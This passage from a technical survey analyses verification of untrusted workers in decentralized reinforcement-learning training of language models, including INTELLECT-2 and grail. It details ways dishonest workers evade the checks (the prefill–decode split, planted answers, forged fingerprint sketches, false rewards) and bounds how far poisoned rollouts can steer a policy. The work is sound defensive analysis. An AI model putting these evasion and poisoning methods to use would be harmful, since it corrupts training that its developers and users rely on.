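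The other checks address particular ways workers could save money. Long answers cost more to generate, so a worker might stop early. The validator accepts a rollout only if it reaches the maximum length or ends with an end-of-text token that had a probability above 0.1. Easy problems are also cheaper, so workers don't choose their own. The software selects the problems using a seed, which is the worker's address times the training step, plus the number of files the worker has already submitted for that step. The validator repeats the selection to check that the worker used the assigned problems.

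Everything in this seed is public and predictable, so someone who can create many addresses could work out in advance which of them will get easy problems, although each address has to register and put up a deposit. The grail network prevents this by using randomness that miners cannot know beforehand. According to grail's *Miner Setup*, it draws each round's randomness from a public random beacon and the latest block of a blockchain.

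The weak point in INTELLECT-2 is the reward, because workers ran the model's programs on their own machines and reported the results. Jaghouar and colleagues isolated the programs in a sandbox, which protects the worker's computer from the generated code but does not stop a worker from sending the trainer false results. The only check they list for reported rewards and advantages is that each value lies within preset bounds.

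Those bounds cannot be tight. The total reward was 1 or 0 for correctness, minus 0.0003 for each token the answer was over or under the requested length. An answer that filled the 32,000-token limit when the prompt asked for 2,000 would lose about 9 points, so bounds that accept all honestly reported rewards must run from roughly −9 to 1, and a worker could report almost anything in that range.

The rollout design did not force this choice. The trainer receives the tokens, so it can count them, and for the 259,000 mathematics problems in the training set it could compare the final answer with the known solution using almost no computation. Only the 26,000 programming problems require running untrusted code on a trusted machine.

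### grail-v0: four bytes per token

Templar Research's validators compute the reward themselves and reject a rollout whose reported reward differs. In a later description of grail, validators test the correctness of generated GPU programs on their own hardware. Reliquary, the network that Fanucci and El Hassani studied, also does its scoring on the trusted side.

To check provenance, grail-v0 uses a smaller fingerprint than TOPLOC. It takes the 32 largest entries of a token's hidden state and sorts each into one of 16 size classes per sign, which gives whole numbers from −15 to 15. The classes are logarithmic, so they are narrower for small entries and wider for large ones. It then multiplies each number by a random coefficient between −127 and 127 and adds the products to get the token's sketch, which fits in four bytes. With only three entries, in classes 12, −9 and 7, and coefficients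 of 50, −20 and 101, the sketch would be 600 + 180 + 707 = 1,487.

The validator picks 16 positions, recomputes their sketches and accepts small differences. The permitted difference starts at 50 and grows for later tokens, where rounding errors have had longer to build up.

Templar Research calculates the odds of forging a proof as follows. No sketch can exceed 32 × 15 × 127 = 60,960 in either direction, so there are 121,921 possible values. If the validator accepts anything within 100 of the right one, 201 of these pass, and a random guess succeeds with probability 0.16%. Guessing all 16 correctly has a probability of about

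$$\left(\frac{201}{121{,}921}\right)^{16}\approx 2^{-148}$$

The 148-bit estimate wrongly assumes that every sketch value is equally likely. A sum of 32 random terms is usually near zero, so a forger who always answered zero would succeed at least 1.3% of the time per position. This reduces the security to about 100 bits at most. Those odds are still too low for anyone to exploit, so the error is harmless in grail-v0.

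Sketches in the later version of grail may be easier to forge than its release notes claim. In April 2026 the grail developer erfanMhi (2026), in *feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap*, halved the number of entries per sketch to 16 and raised the starting tolerance from 30 to 6,000, after measuring 545 million positions on six models and three types of graphics card. The release notes put the probability of forgery at 10⁻¹⁶⁷ for 32 positions, which is correct only if there are about two billion equally likely sketch values. If the size classes and coefficients are still those of grail-v0, there are only 60,961 possible values, and most sketches fall within 4,500 of zero. A worker that answered zero every time would then pass at more than four positions in five, and would pass at all 32 with a probability of at least 0.2%.

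So the wider tolerance may have left the sketch with little power to detect cheating by itself. The same release changed another test, in which miners report the probability of each token they chose. The validator used to apply its tolerances position by position, but it now computes its own values at 32 positions and rejects the rollout if the median discrepancy exceeds 10%. In 430,650 trials with honest miners, the largest median was 6.6%, so the test raised no false alarms. Those trials don't measure how often the test misses cheating, and the median can stay low when a minority of the positions are far off.

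### Right hidden states, wrong text

A forger does not need to guess. Two manipulations appeared soon after grail-v0 went live, and both used genuine hidden states.

In the first, which Templar Research calls the prefill–decode split, a miner wrote the text with a small model, then ran the finished text through the assigned model in a single pass, as validation does, to obtain the fingerprints. In the second, the miner changed the first few tokens of a completion to insert a shortcut or the answer itself. This left the model nothing to work out, so completions became very short.

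Ong and colleagues had already listed low-compute decoding among TOPLOC's limitations. Karvonen and colleagues explain the underlying problem most precisely when they say that fingerprints of this kind prove "reconstructability" and not "generation authenticity". Any text produces some hidden states when the right model processes it, so a matching fingerprint shows that somebody ran the model over these tokens, but not where the tokens came from. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), which used the grail proof with 7-billion-parameter models, therefore claims too much when it states that the proof prevents miners from submitting rollouts generated with outdated or modified weights.

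The remedy in grail-v0 was to check the probability that the assigned model gave each token the miner submitted, which the validator also gets from its pass over the text. A model rarely picks tokens to which it assigns almost no probability, but a smaller model often picks tokens to which the larger one assigns almost none. If this happens at 12% of positions, the median probability hardly changes, but the 10th percentile falls almost to zero. Templar Research tried several other statistics, such as skewness, and found them too noisy. It applies the test twice, once to the whole rollout and once to the opening tokens, where the planted answers were.

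INTELLECT-2 reports using a similar test, but its account of text from honest workers differs from Templar Research's. It says that token probabilities in such text cluster near 1, and that a second cluster near 0 indicates a smaller model. Templar Research found both clusters in text that honest workers generated with large models, and only the cluster near 0 in text from small models. The expected pattern evidently depends on the model and the sampling settings, so a threshold chosen for one network may not suit another.

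Sampling settings have also caused errors in grail. The validator ignored them, so honest rollouts failed whenever the network used non-standard settings. The April 2026 release fixed this and a separate bug in the prompt check. If a miner left out one group of rollouts, the validator's seeds shifted by one place and every prompt from that miner failed.

Because the token test can fail honest rollouts, grail-v0 treats a single failure as a warning and bans a miner only when a large fraction of its sampled rollouts fail. It bans a miner immediately for a failed sketch. Templar Research acknowledges that its tests do not formally rule out other uses of a model that needs less compute, and a cheat that keeps the low end of the probabilities looking normal would pass.

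### Fixing the random choices

A stricter solution is for the network to assign the seed for the random numbers a worker uses to choose tokens. Most inference software chooses a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the candidate with the highest total. With the seed, the validator can generate the same random numbers and repeat the choice.

Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.3 and 1.2. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so an honest worker returns the second token. If a worker returns the first, the gap is 0.4. Rounding can change an honest worker's choice when the totals are close, so the validator averages these gaps over many tokens before it judges a worker.

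Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and at most of the remaining positions only two or three alternatives were plausible. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost without error from 300 tokens. When the worker and validator had different graphics cards, detection took up to a few thousand tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model, a length that reasoning rollouts often reach. On a 30-billion-parameter model, a small change in sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of token choices, was hard to distinguish from hardware noise.

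Averaging is less suited to catching a planted answer, though, because ten false tokens would almost disappear among 5,000 honest ones. The validator would also have to look at the largest gaps, and Karvonen and colleagues describe variants of the score that give rare, large gaps more weight. Of all the methods here, an assigned sampling seed leaves a worker the least room to lie about where its text came from, but neither INTELLECT-2 nor grail-v0 lists one among its checks.

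Much of the verification research published in 2026 is about customers who buy answers from a company and cannot see the model's weights, which is a harder problem than the trainer's. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tries to identify the model behind a service from single-token answers, using a few hundred tokens in total. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also addresses companies that bill for more tokens than they generated. *NanoZK* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a computation is correct without revealing the weights.

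An open network sends its weights to every worker, so it doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs to keep them secret, and its validators can check rollouts by running the model. Such proofs would also be far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need 23 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) still puts the proving time for large models at minutes per query and proposes binding each hidden state to a short commitment instead.

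Trainers can also use one defense from the customer's problem, which is to require a fingerprint before the worker knows what will be checked. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a loophole in schemes that request a fingerprint only after the answer, because the company can serve a cheap model and run the advertised one only when someone requests a fingerprint. Its protocol makes the company commit to a record of the model's internal features before that request. INTELLECT-2's workers also create their fingerprints before they know which files the validator will check. But early commitment doesn't stop the prefill–decode split, because the miner can run the assigned model over its borrowed text before committing.

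### Checking late, or only some of the time

In grail-v0, validators check rollouts too late to keep bad ones out of training. The network works in windows of about six minutes. Miners generate rollouts in one window, and in the next, validators check those rollouts while the trainer is already learning from them. Templar Research calls the trainer's input "verified", but at that point the validators have verified only the miners' earlier work. The trainer takes rollouts from miners with a good record, on the assumption that their new rollouts are also good.

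Templar Research argues that a trusted miner who turns dishonest can affect only one window, and reports that this did not destabilize training. But a two-hour ban lasts 20 windows, so a miner whom the trainer trusted again immediately afterwards could cheat in about one window out of 21. Even one window can include thousands of rollouts, since the most productive miner delivered over 7,000 in six minutes. Stable training is also weak evidence that the model is unharmed, because a planted habit need not disturb training.

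In the later description of grail, the trainer uses "validated rollouts", which is too close to the earlier "verified" to show that the order has changed.

INTELLECT-2's trainer read only files that its validators had accepted, but the validators saved time by checking a random subset. If they check one file in ten, a worker that cheats on every file gets nine past them, on average, before they catch it. Random checks can still deter a worker that only wants to save money, because it cannot tell which files will be checked, and cheating loses money once the penalty exceeds the savings on about nine files.

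This kind of deterrence depends on the worker wanting to be paid, and so does the scoring formula in grail-v0. A miner's score is proportional to the fourth power of its share of the rollouts, so an operator who splits its hardware evenly between two accounts earns an eighth of what it would with one. This discourages workers who want money from creating disposable identities. An attacker who wants to change the policy can accept losing the deposit, the score and the account. Only checks that finish before the optimizer step protect against such an attacker.

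### Selection after the checks

Both trainers discard many rollouts that have passed every test. INTELLECT-2 dropped groups whose rewards were all equal, since these have zero advantages, and kept collecting until it had a full batch of groups with nonzero advantages. In grail-v0, the miners produce three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer can use. After dropping groups with equal rewards, the trainer ranks the rest by reward per token and by how much the advantages vary within the group, and trains on the top fraction.

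Dropping groups with equal rewards selects for learning value rather than filtering out bad data, and it can favour a worker that cheats. If a worker honestly reports 16 failures in a group of 16, the rewards are equal and the trainer drops the group. If it reports one of those failures as a success, the rewards differ and the trainer keeps the group. The selection step by itself makes this problem worse, but recomputing the rewards stops it.

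The planted answers in grail-v0 would have benefited from the ranking in the same way, because they made completions short and correct, which gave them a high reward per token. The ranking cannot distinguish a model that found a quick solution from a miner that wrote the solution into the first line, so the token test has to catch the miner first.

### Are these networks still running?

INTELLECT-2 was a two-week series of training runs, while grail was meant to continue indefinitely. Grail's future became uncertain on April 9, 2026, the day of the software release described above. Its developer, Covenant AI, announced that it was leaving Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted grail and paid its miners. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to its projects and promised to continue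 decentralized training elsewhere.

Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He also claimed that Covenant's three networks were not running at the time, according to index.vn. Gaspar (2026), in *State of Bittensor*, names grail as one of the three and adds that Covenant sold all its tokens in them. A large release on the day Covenant left shows that the developers were still working on grail, but not that miners were using it. It is unclear whether grail has run since.

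TOPLOC is also used outside training. On Bittensor, engy sells answers from open models that run on strangers' consumer graphics cards, and it requires a TOPLOC fingerprint with every response. It is also introducing random audits in which a worker must reveal selected matrix multiplications for an auditor to recompute.

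## How far can one dishonest worker push the policy in each design?

Suppose a dishonest worker gets past every check. In the update design, it sends a vector, which can have any direction and length until a robust rule limits it. The vector can point directly opposite the true gradient, or change one weight and leave billions of others unchanged. In the rollout design, the worker sends only tokens, so it can cause only updates that some text would produce.

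*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes the same contrast for image classifiers using three nested regions. The largest contains every possible vector, the next contains only the gradients that some input can produce, and the smallest contains only the gradients of valid images. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image gives an attacker 3,072 numbers to choose, far fewer than the number of weights in most networks.

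A worker that writes text has a finite number of options because tokens are discrete, but the number is so large that this offers little protection by itself. The useful protection is a limit on how much any one text can change the policy.

### The limit on one rollout

Let N be the number of tokens in the batch. A rollout with advantage A and tokens o₁ to o_T contributes

$$c=\frac{A}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p(o_t)$$

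The advantage is at most √(G − 1) in a group of G rewards. Let x be the difference between one reward and the group's mean, so that the advantage is x divided by the standard deviation. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other G − 1 deviations add up to −x. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which makes it x²/(G − 1). Adding x² gives a total of at least x²G/(G − 1) for all G squares. This total is also G times the variance, so x is at most √(G − 1) standard deviations.

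For a group of 16 the limit is 3.87, and a rollout reaches it when the other fifteen rewards are equal. The advantages in any group with unequal rewards have a root mean square of exactly 1, so no rollout gets more than 3.87 times the typical weight. Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation. This lowers the limit to (G − 1)/√G, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows, or 3.75 for a group of 16.

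The size of the rewards makes no difference, so a worker that falsely reported a reward of one million would still get an advantage of 3.87. The drawback, which *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* also points out, is that a tiny difference in reward earns the same advantage as a complete success among failures. Under INTELLECT-2's length penalty, if fifteen answers failed at the 32,000-token maximum and a sixteenth failed one token sooner, the standard formula would give the sixteenth an advantage of 3.87.

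All this assumes that the trainer computes the advantages. If the trainer instead accepts advantages that workers report, the limit is whatever bound the validators place on those values.

The other factor is the gradient of a token's log-probability. At each position, the policy computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient with respect to the chosen token's logit is 1 − π, where π is that token's probability. For every other logit, it is the negative of the corresponding token's probability. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the worker chose the last, the gradient is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), with a length of 1.16.

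In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove that this length is at most √2(1 − π), so it cannot exceed √2 for any token. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − π, so their squares add up to at most (1 − π)², and the chosen token adds another (1 − π)² to the squared length.

Because the gradient depends on π, an attacker can push the policy harder with unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 95% has a gradient of at most 0.07, while one with a probability of 1% has a gradient of at least 0.99, which is at least 14 times as large. Updates on unlikely tokens also change the probabilities of other tokens. When Yang and colleagues updated a 7-billion-parameter model only on tokens with probabilities below 25%, the probabilities of tokens above 75% changed more than when they updated the model only on those likely tokens.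 A few improbable tokens can therefore alter the policy's behaviour on text that the attacker never sent. However, the probability tests in INTELLECT-2 and grail check for improbable tokens, so the tokens that push the policy hardest are also the easiest to detect.

A limit on the logits is not yet a limit on the weights. For the output layer the conversion is simple: *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives the weight gradient as the logit gradient times the hidden state, so its size is the product of their lengths. For deeper layers, Yang and colleagues assume that each layer stretches a gradient by at most some factor, and they multiply the factors. If M is the largest overall factor for the whole network, one rollout contributes at most

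$$\|c\|\le\frac{T}{N}\sqrt{2(G-1)}\;M$$

For a group of 16, this is 5.5 × M times the rollout's share of the batch's tokens. M is hard to estimate. If each of 64 layers could multiply a gradient's size by 1.5, together they could multiply it by about 2 × 10¹¹. The limit exists, but nobody has shown that it is small for a large model.

A dishonest worker can also gain influence by submitting longer rollouts if the loss is averaged over tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues averaged it this way instead of giving every rollout equal weight, and used 512 rollouts per optimizer step. If 511 of them had 4,000 tokens and one had 32,000, the long one would get 1.5% of the weight, compared with 0.2% under equal weighting.

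### One dishonest rollout among sixteen

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the advantages in a group of G rollouts when k of them succeed and rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)). The table applies these formulas to a group of 16 rollouts, one of which is dishonest.

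| Successes among the 15 honest rollouts | If the dishonest rollout fails | If the dishonest rollout succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All advantages 0 | Dishonest rollout 3.87, honest failures −0.26 |
| 1 | Honest success 3.87, all failures −0.26 | Both successes 2.65, honest failures −0.38 |
| 8 | Successes 1, failures −1 | Successes 0.88, failures −1.13 |
| 15 | Dishonest rollout −3.87, honest successes 0.26 | All advantages 0 |

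The dishonest rollout changes the weight of rollouts that other workers produced. If one honest worker solves a hard problem alone, a second, planted solution cuts the honest solution's advantage from 3.87 to 2.65. If all fifteen honest workers fail, the group would have no effect without a planted solution. With one, it pushes the policy towards the planted text and away from the honest text, because the planted rollout has an advantage of 3.87 and the honest advantages total −3.87.

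Bay and Yearick (2026) give the update for the whole group in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*:

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Here s̄₊ is the average gradient of the correct rollouts' log-probabilities and s̄₋ is the average for the incorrect ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.24 when one reward in 16 differs from the rest, 0.5 when half the rollouts are correct, and zero when all the rewards are equal.

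Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would agree on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. If all the honest rollouts are correct, a dishonest worker can activate the group by failing. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers a trainer that adds artificial failures to an all-correct group. By its formula, the advantage of each of eight correct answers rises from 0.33 with one added failure to 0.97 with eight. Colluding workers who failed on purpose would have the same effect.

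The group formula also shows why copying a good solution and changing only the final answer is a weak form of sabotage. The worker hopes that the trainer will discourage the good reasoning, but the honest solutions contain much the same reasoning, so most of its contribution cancels in s̄₊ − s̄₋. The dishonest text has to differ from the honest text to have much effect.

In INTELLECT-2, each group probably came from a single worker, because workers reported advantages, which they could compute only from a complete group. If so, a dishonest worker could not distort anyone else's advantages, but it controlled every answer in its own group. It could write eight correct answers in a style it wanted to promote and eight incorrect ones in a style it wanted to suppress, which would raise the factor from 0.24 to 0.5. Such a group would make up one thirty-second of an optimizer step.

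Dropping the division by the standard deviation reduces a lone outlier's influence. According to Bay and Yearick, this squares the factor, which falls from 0.24 to 0.06 for one rollout in 16 and from 0.5 to 0.25 for an even split. But the advantage then depends on the size of the reward. INTELLECT-2's rewards range from roughly −9 to 1, so a worker that reported −9 in a group with fifteen rewards of 1 would get an advantage of −9.4 instead of −3.87. Without the division, the trainer therefore has to compute rewards itself.

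### What the importance ratio misses

Trainers often take several optimizer steps on one set of rollouts, so the policy changes before they have used the whole set. GRPO corrects for this with an importance ratio for each token, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The ratio could in principle also expose text from a different model. If a worker's own model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the trainer's policy gives it 0.001, the ratio is 0.002.

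The INTELLECT-2 trainer did not make this comparison. It computed the ratio's denominator with its own weights at the start of the step, because the probabilities from the workers' inference software were not numerically stable. Both probabilities therefore came from the same policy, so the ratio started at exactly 1 for any text, regardless of its source.

Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, separate the two quantities that a single ratio mixes:

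$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

In this formula, μ_old is the generating machine's probability, π_old is the trainer's probability for the same version of the policy, and π_θ is the trainer's current probability. Foreign text affects the first factor on the right. Standard clipping treats that factor as 1 and acts only on the second.

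Clipping the second factor limits later drift. INTELLECT-2 used a range of 0.8 to 1.2, so a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. These changes are measured from a new starting point with each set of rollouts, so an attacker whose token started at 0.1% and gained 20% each time would reach 50% after about 34 sets.

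If a token has a negative advantage but its probability has risen, ordinary clipping does not apply, and the ratio can multiply the token's effect on the policy without limit. Jaghouar and colleagues found that ratios of a hundred or more made training unstable, so they stopped such tokens from contributing once the ratio passed 4. For a group of 16, this limits a negative token's weight to 4 × 3.87 = 15.5. The limit derived above for one rollout assumes a ratio of 1, so it must be multiplied by 1.2 for positive advantages and by 4 for negative ones.

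Later training systems do use the generating machine's probabilities. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a run that masked tokens with ratios outside a set range and dropped any rollout containing a ratio below 0.00001. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) surveys other filters. IcePop sets limits on the ratio, KPop uses a different measure of the gap between the two probabilities, and M2PO masks the tokens with the largest discrepancies until the average of the rest falls below a threshold.

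These filters were built to handle numerical errors and outdated policies. INTELLECT-3 ran on a cluster of 512 graphics cards, and its operators had no reason to distrust the probabilities those cards reported. On an open network, a worker that uses the prefill–decode split can report the assigned policy's own probabilities for its borrowed text. The ratio will then be close to 1, so all these filters will let the text through. To detect improbable text, a trainer has to directly test the probabilities it computes itself, as grail's validators do.

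### What clipping the gradient misses

Most trainers also limit the length of the gradient before they apply it. INTELLECT-2 used a limit of 0.1. If the summed gradient is longer than the limit, the trainer scales the whole vector down to that length, which leaves each rollout's share of the gradient unchanged.

For example, in a policy with two weights, the honest rollouts might contribute (0.3, 0) to the gradient and the dishonest ones (0, 0.4). The sum has a length of 0.5, so the trainer multiplies it by 0.2 to clip it to a length of 0.1, which gives (0.06, 0.08). Without the dishonest rollouts, the clipped gradient would have been (0.1, 0). The attacker has cut the honest progress by 40%, from 0.1 to 0.06, and added a larger component of 0.08 in a direction of its own.

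The same clipping gives even less protection to an update design that sums vectors without a robust rule. Clipping limits only the length of the step, so a worker that sends (0, 1000) determines almost all of its direction and leaves honest progress of 0.00003.

To limit one contributor's share, the trainer would have to clip the gradient from each rollout or group before adding them. It would then need to compute each gradient separately, whereas ordinary training computes the sum directly.

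### A limited push is not always a smaller one

A robust rule also limits vectors, so the fair comparison is between the two designs' limits. Let S be the maximum norm of one rollout's gradient, averaged over its tokens. In the group formula, the factor is at most ½ and the difference between the two averages is at most 2S, so no group can contribute more than S. If all rollouts have the same number of tokens, a worker that supplies a fraction α of the groups adds at most αS to the average update. This bound doesn't require an honest majority.

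The limit from a robust rule depends instead on the spread among honest workers' vectors. Suppose the gradients of single honest groups have a spread of s and each worker averages 16 groups, so the honest workers' vectors have a spread of s/4. With 10% of the workers dishonest, the proved limit on the trimmed mean's error is 0.23s. If the most extreme text has a gradient of size S = 10s, rollouts from the same 10% could push the average by s, over four times as far.

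Accepting rollouts instead of vectors from workers therefore does not guarantee a smaller worst case. A good robust rule over well-averaged honest vectors can have a lower limit than a plain average over rollouts. Under the same assumptions, rollouts have the lower limit only when the dishonest share approaches one half. At 49%, the limit is 15s for the trimmed mean and 4.9s for rollouts.

S = 10s is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured S for a large language model. Text that reaches S may be difficult to find, and it would also have to receive the right advantage and pass the checks on its origin, whereas a vector from a dishonest worker only has to satisfy the aggregation rule.

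### Poisoned data and poisoned gradients

Research on supervised learning, in which models learn from examples with given answers, has compared the same two attacks for years. A worker can send any vector in place of its gradient, which is a gradient attack, or supply false training examples from which the gradients are computed correctly, which is data poisoning. Some studies find the two equally harmful, and others do not.

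In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study personalized federated learning, in which each user has their own model and a penalty ties it to a shared global model. They prove that one strategic user can move the global model to a chosen target with a gradient attack if and only if that user can bring it as close to the target as they want with a false dataset.

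The proof converts a gradient attack into a data-poisoning attack in two steps. First, a gradient attack that converges to a fixed vector has the same final effect as a false personal model that keeps producing that vector. Second, the attacker labels many examples with the false model, and honest training on those examples recovers it. For linear regression, one extreme example is enough. In a test on handwritten digits, 2,000 crafted images were enough to defeat ten honest users who each had 6,000 images.

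The theory requires a convex loss (roughly, bowl-shaped with no separate valleys), a constant learning rate and an attack that converges. Enough honest data from a user must also reliably recover that user's preferred model, and the server must simply add up the gradients. Deep networks generally fail the recovery condition, because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the behaviour, so there is no single set of weights to recover. The theory does cover the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed, provided that the attacker can find inputs that produce the required hidden states. Farhadkhani and colleagues' gradient attack on the digits failed when they used a penalty that limits the length of every user's gradient.

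Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether the threat extends to whole neural networks. Their attacker computes a harmful gradient, then searches for images whose gradients are as close to it as possible. This technique, gradient inversion, comes from privacy attacks that reconstruct training images from gradients. The attacker sees the current weights and crafts new images at every step, but does not see the honest images in the batch.

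With plain averaging and basic gradient descent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, poisoning 1% of each batch made three of four runs diverge and reduced the network's accuracy to that of random guessing. With Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient, the poisoned images did little more than slow training. Even when 20% of each batch was poisoned, the best accuracy fell from 67% to between 61% and 63%, although the network needed 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach it instead of 4. Direct gradient attacks using 1% of the messages reduced accuracy to 10% with either optimizer.

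A robust rule did not always help. Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10% dishonest gradients, kept 91% of the gradients from one kind of poisoned image when 5% of the batch was poisoned. The attack was weaker when the images had to be valid, and weaker still when they had to resemble real photographs. This is good evidence that the size of the reachable set matters, and it suggests that checks on the data can reduce the damage even if they miss some attacks.

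Two theoretical results seem to disagree about whether poisoned data is less harmful than arbitrary updates once the server uses a robust rule. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove that restricting attackers to false data reduces the worst-case training error by at most a constant factor. For a broad class of losses, the unavoidable error under either attack is proportional to αζ²/μ, where ζ² measures how much the honest workers' data differ and μ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. The trimmed mean, combined with running averages of each worker's gradients, keeps the error to this order even against Byzantine workers, which can send arbitrary updates.

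Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about unseen data in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*. They measure stability, which is how much the trained model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. With f dishonest workers among K, poisoned data adds a term of order f/(K − f). Byzantine workers add a term of at least order √(f/(K − 2f)) when f is at least K/3. For 15 workers, the two expressions are 0.5 and 1 with five dishonest workers, and 0.88 and 2.6 with seven. The result applies to convex losses and a rule that averages the K − f vectors that agree best.

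The gap arises because Byzantine workers can observe the honest workers' vectors and react to them. In the proof, they reverse their push when they detect a slight change in those vectors, so changing one example leads to a very different model. Workers who poison data must choose their datasets before training starts, and their gradients still come from a smooth loss. Below one third, Boudou and colleagues do not prove a gap of this order, but Byzantine workers also did more damage than data poisoners in their simulations there.

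| Work | What it compares | How the server combines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | Final models an attacker can reach | Plain sum | Same for both attacks |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Accuracy of attacked image networks | Average or Multi-Krum | Poisoning can be as severe but succeeds less often |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | Worst-case training error | Robust rule | Same order for both |
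| Boudou and colleagues | Stability and error on unseen data | Robust rule | Byzantine workers do more damage |

These results are compatible because they concern different questions. An attacker may be able to reach the same final model with data as with gradients, but need more attempts or fail against a particular optimizer. Two attacks can also disturb the direction of training equally but differ in how much the final model depends on a single honest example. Boudou and colleagues add that honest workers draw fresh data at every step in the 2024 analysis, whereas the datasets are fixed in advance in theirs. With fresh data, the two kinds of attack produce comparable errors on new examples too.

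None of the four works studies reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, an attacker can choose both the input and its label, whereas in the rollout design the trainer assigns the prompt and, if it computes the reward, decides whether the text counts as good or bad. The supervised setting also has no equivalent of the advantage, which lets one worker's data change the weight of another's. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to false preference labels because GRPO doesn't use preference labels, but the paper assumes a trusted operator and excludes untrusted rollout workers.

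A dishonest rollout worker also falls between the two kinds of attacker that Boudou and colleagues compare. It can send only data, but it receives new weights every round and can choose new text each time instead of committing to a dataset. This is close to the attacker in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Assuming access to the current weights was generous to that attacker, but an open network sends the weights to every worker. In INTELLECT-2, though, they were at least two steps old by the time the trainer used the rollouts. Searching for harmful text is harder than searching for harmful images, because an attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace a whole token.

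## Do the guarantees hold when the rule is applied to rollouts?

A trainer that holds every worker's rollouts can do the workers' arithmetic for them. Let R_k be the set of rollouts that worker k sent. For each worker, the trainer computes

$$g_k=\frac{1}{|R_k|}\sum_{i\in R_k}A_i\,\nabla\log p(\tau_i\mid\theta)$$

and then applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, to g₁ to g_K. An honest worker in the update design would have computed the same g_k from the same rollouts. A dishonest worker's tokens produce some vector, and the definition of a robust rule covers every possible vector. So the limit on the rule's squared error, κσ², holds without a new proof. Farhadkhani and colleagues make the same point about supervised learning: a defence against arbitrary vectors is also a defence against false data.

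The trainer can often do better than this limit by checking the rollouts first. With three dishonest workers in ten, the trimmed mean's error is provably at most 2.8σ. If the trainer uses provenance checks to expel two of the three, and knows that at most one dishonest worker remains, the limit falls to 1.1σ.

A server that receives only update vectors cannot recompute a reward or test whether the assigned model wrote the text, because it doesn't have the text. It could also request the tokens, but it would have to compute the gradient itself to confirm that a vector matches them, which the trainer does in the rollout design.

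### What the argument requires

The trainer has to identify which worker sent each rollout and group the rollouts by worker. It also needs an honest majority of workers, as does a server that aggregates worker-computed updates.

The guarantees require that workers not share comparison groups. The theorems assume that dishonest workers can see the honest vectors but can't change them. In GRPO, a dishonest rollout in a shared group changes the honest vectors because it alters the advantages of the other rollouts in the group. If the trainer fills groups of 16 at random and 10% of rollouts are dishonest, 79% of honest rollouts share a group with at least one dishonest rollout. A robust rule would still return something close to the average of the honest workers' vectors, but the attackers would already have altered that average. Giving each worker whole groups avoids the problem.

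The separation also requires more memory. Ordinary training adds up the rollouts' gradients as it goes and stores one vector. A robust rule needs all K gradients, and for a policy with 32 billion weights, each gradient takes 64 GB at two bytes per weight.

Finally, each worker must supply enough rollouts for averaging to help. INTELLECT-2 used 512 rollouts per optimizer step, in 32 groups of 16. Split evenly among eight workers, that would be four groups each, and averaging four groups only halves the spread. The trainer could instead keep a running average of each worker's gradients over many steps, as the workers do in the algorithms of Ganesh et al. and Farhadkhani et al., but it would then have to store one average per worker between steps.

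### Why single rollouts are the wrong unit

Applying the median or trimmed mean to the gradients of single rollouts, without grouping them first, can remove most of the learning signal even when every worker is honest.

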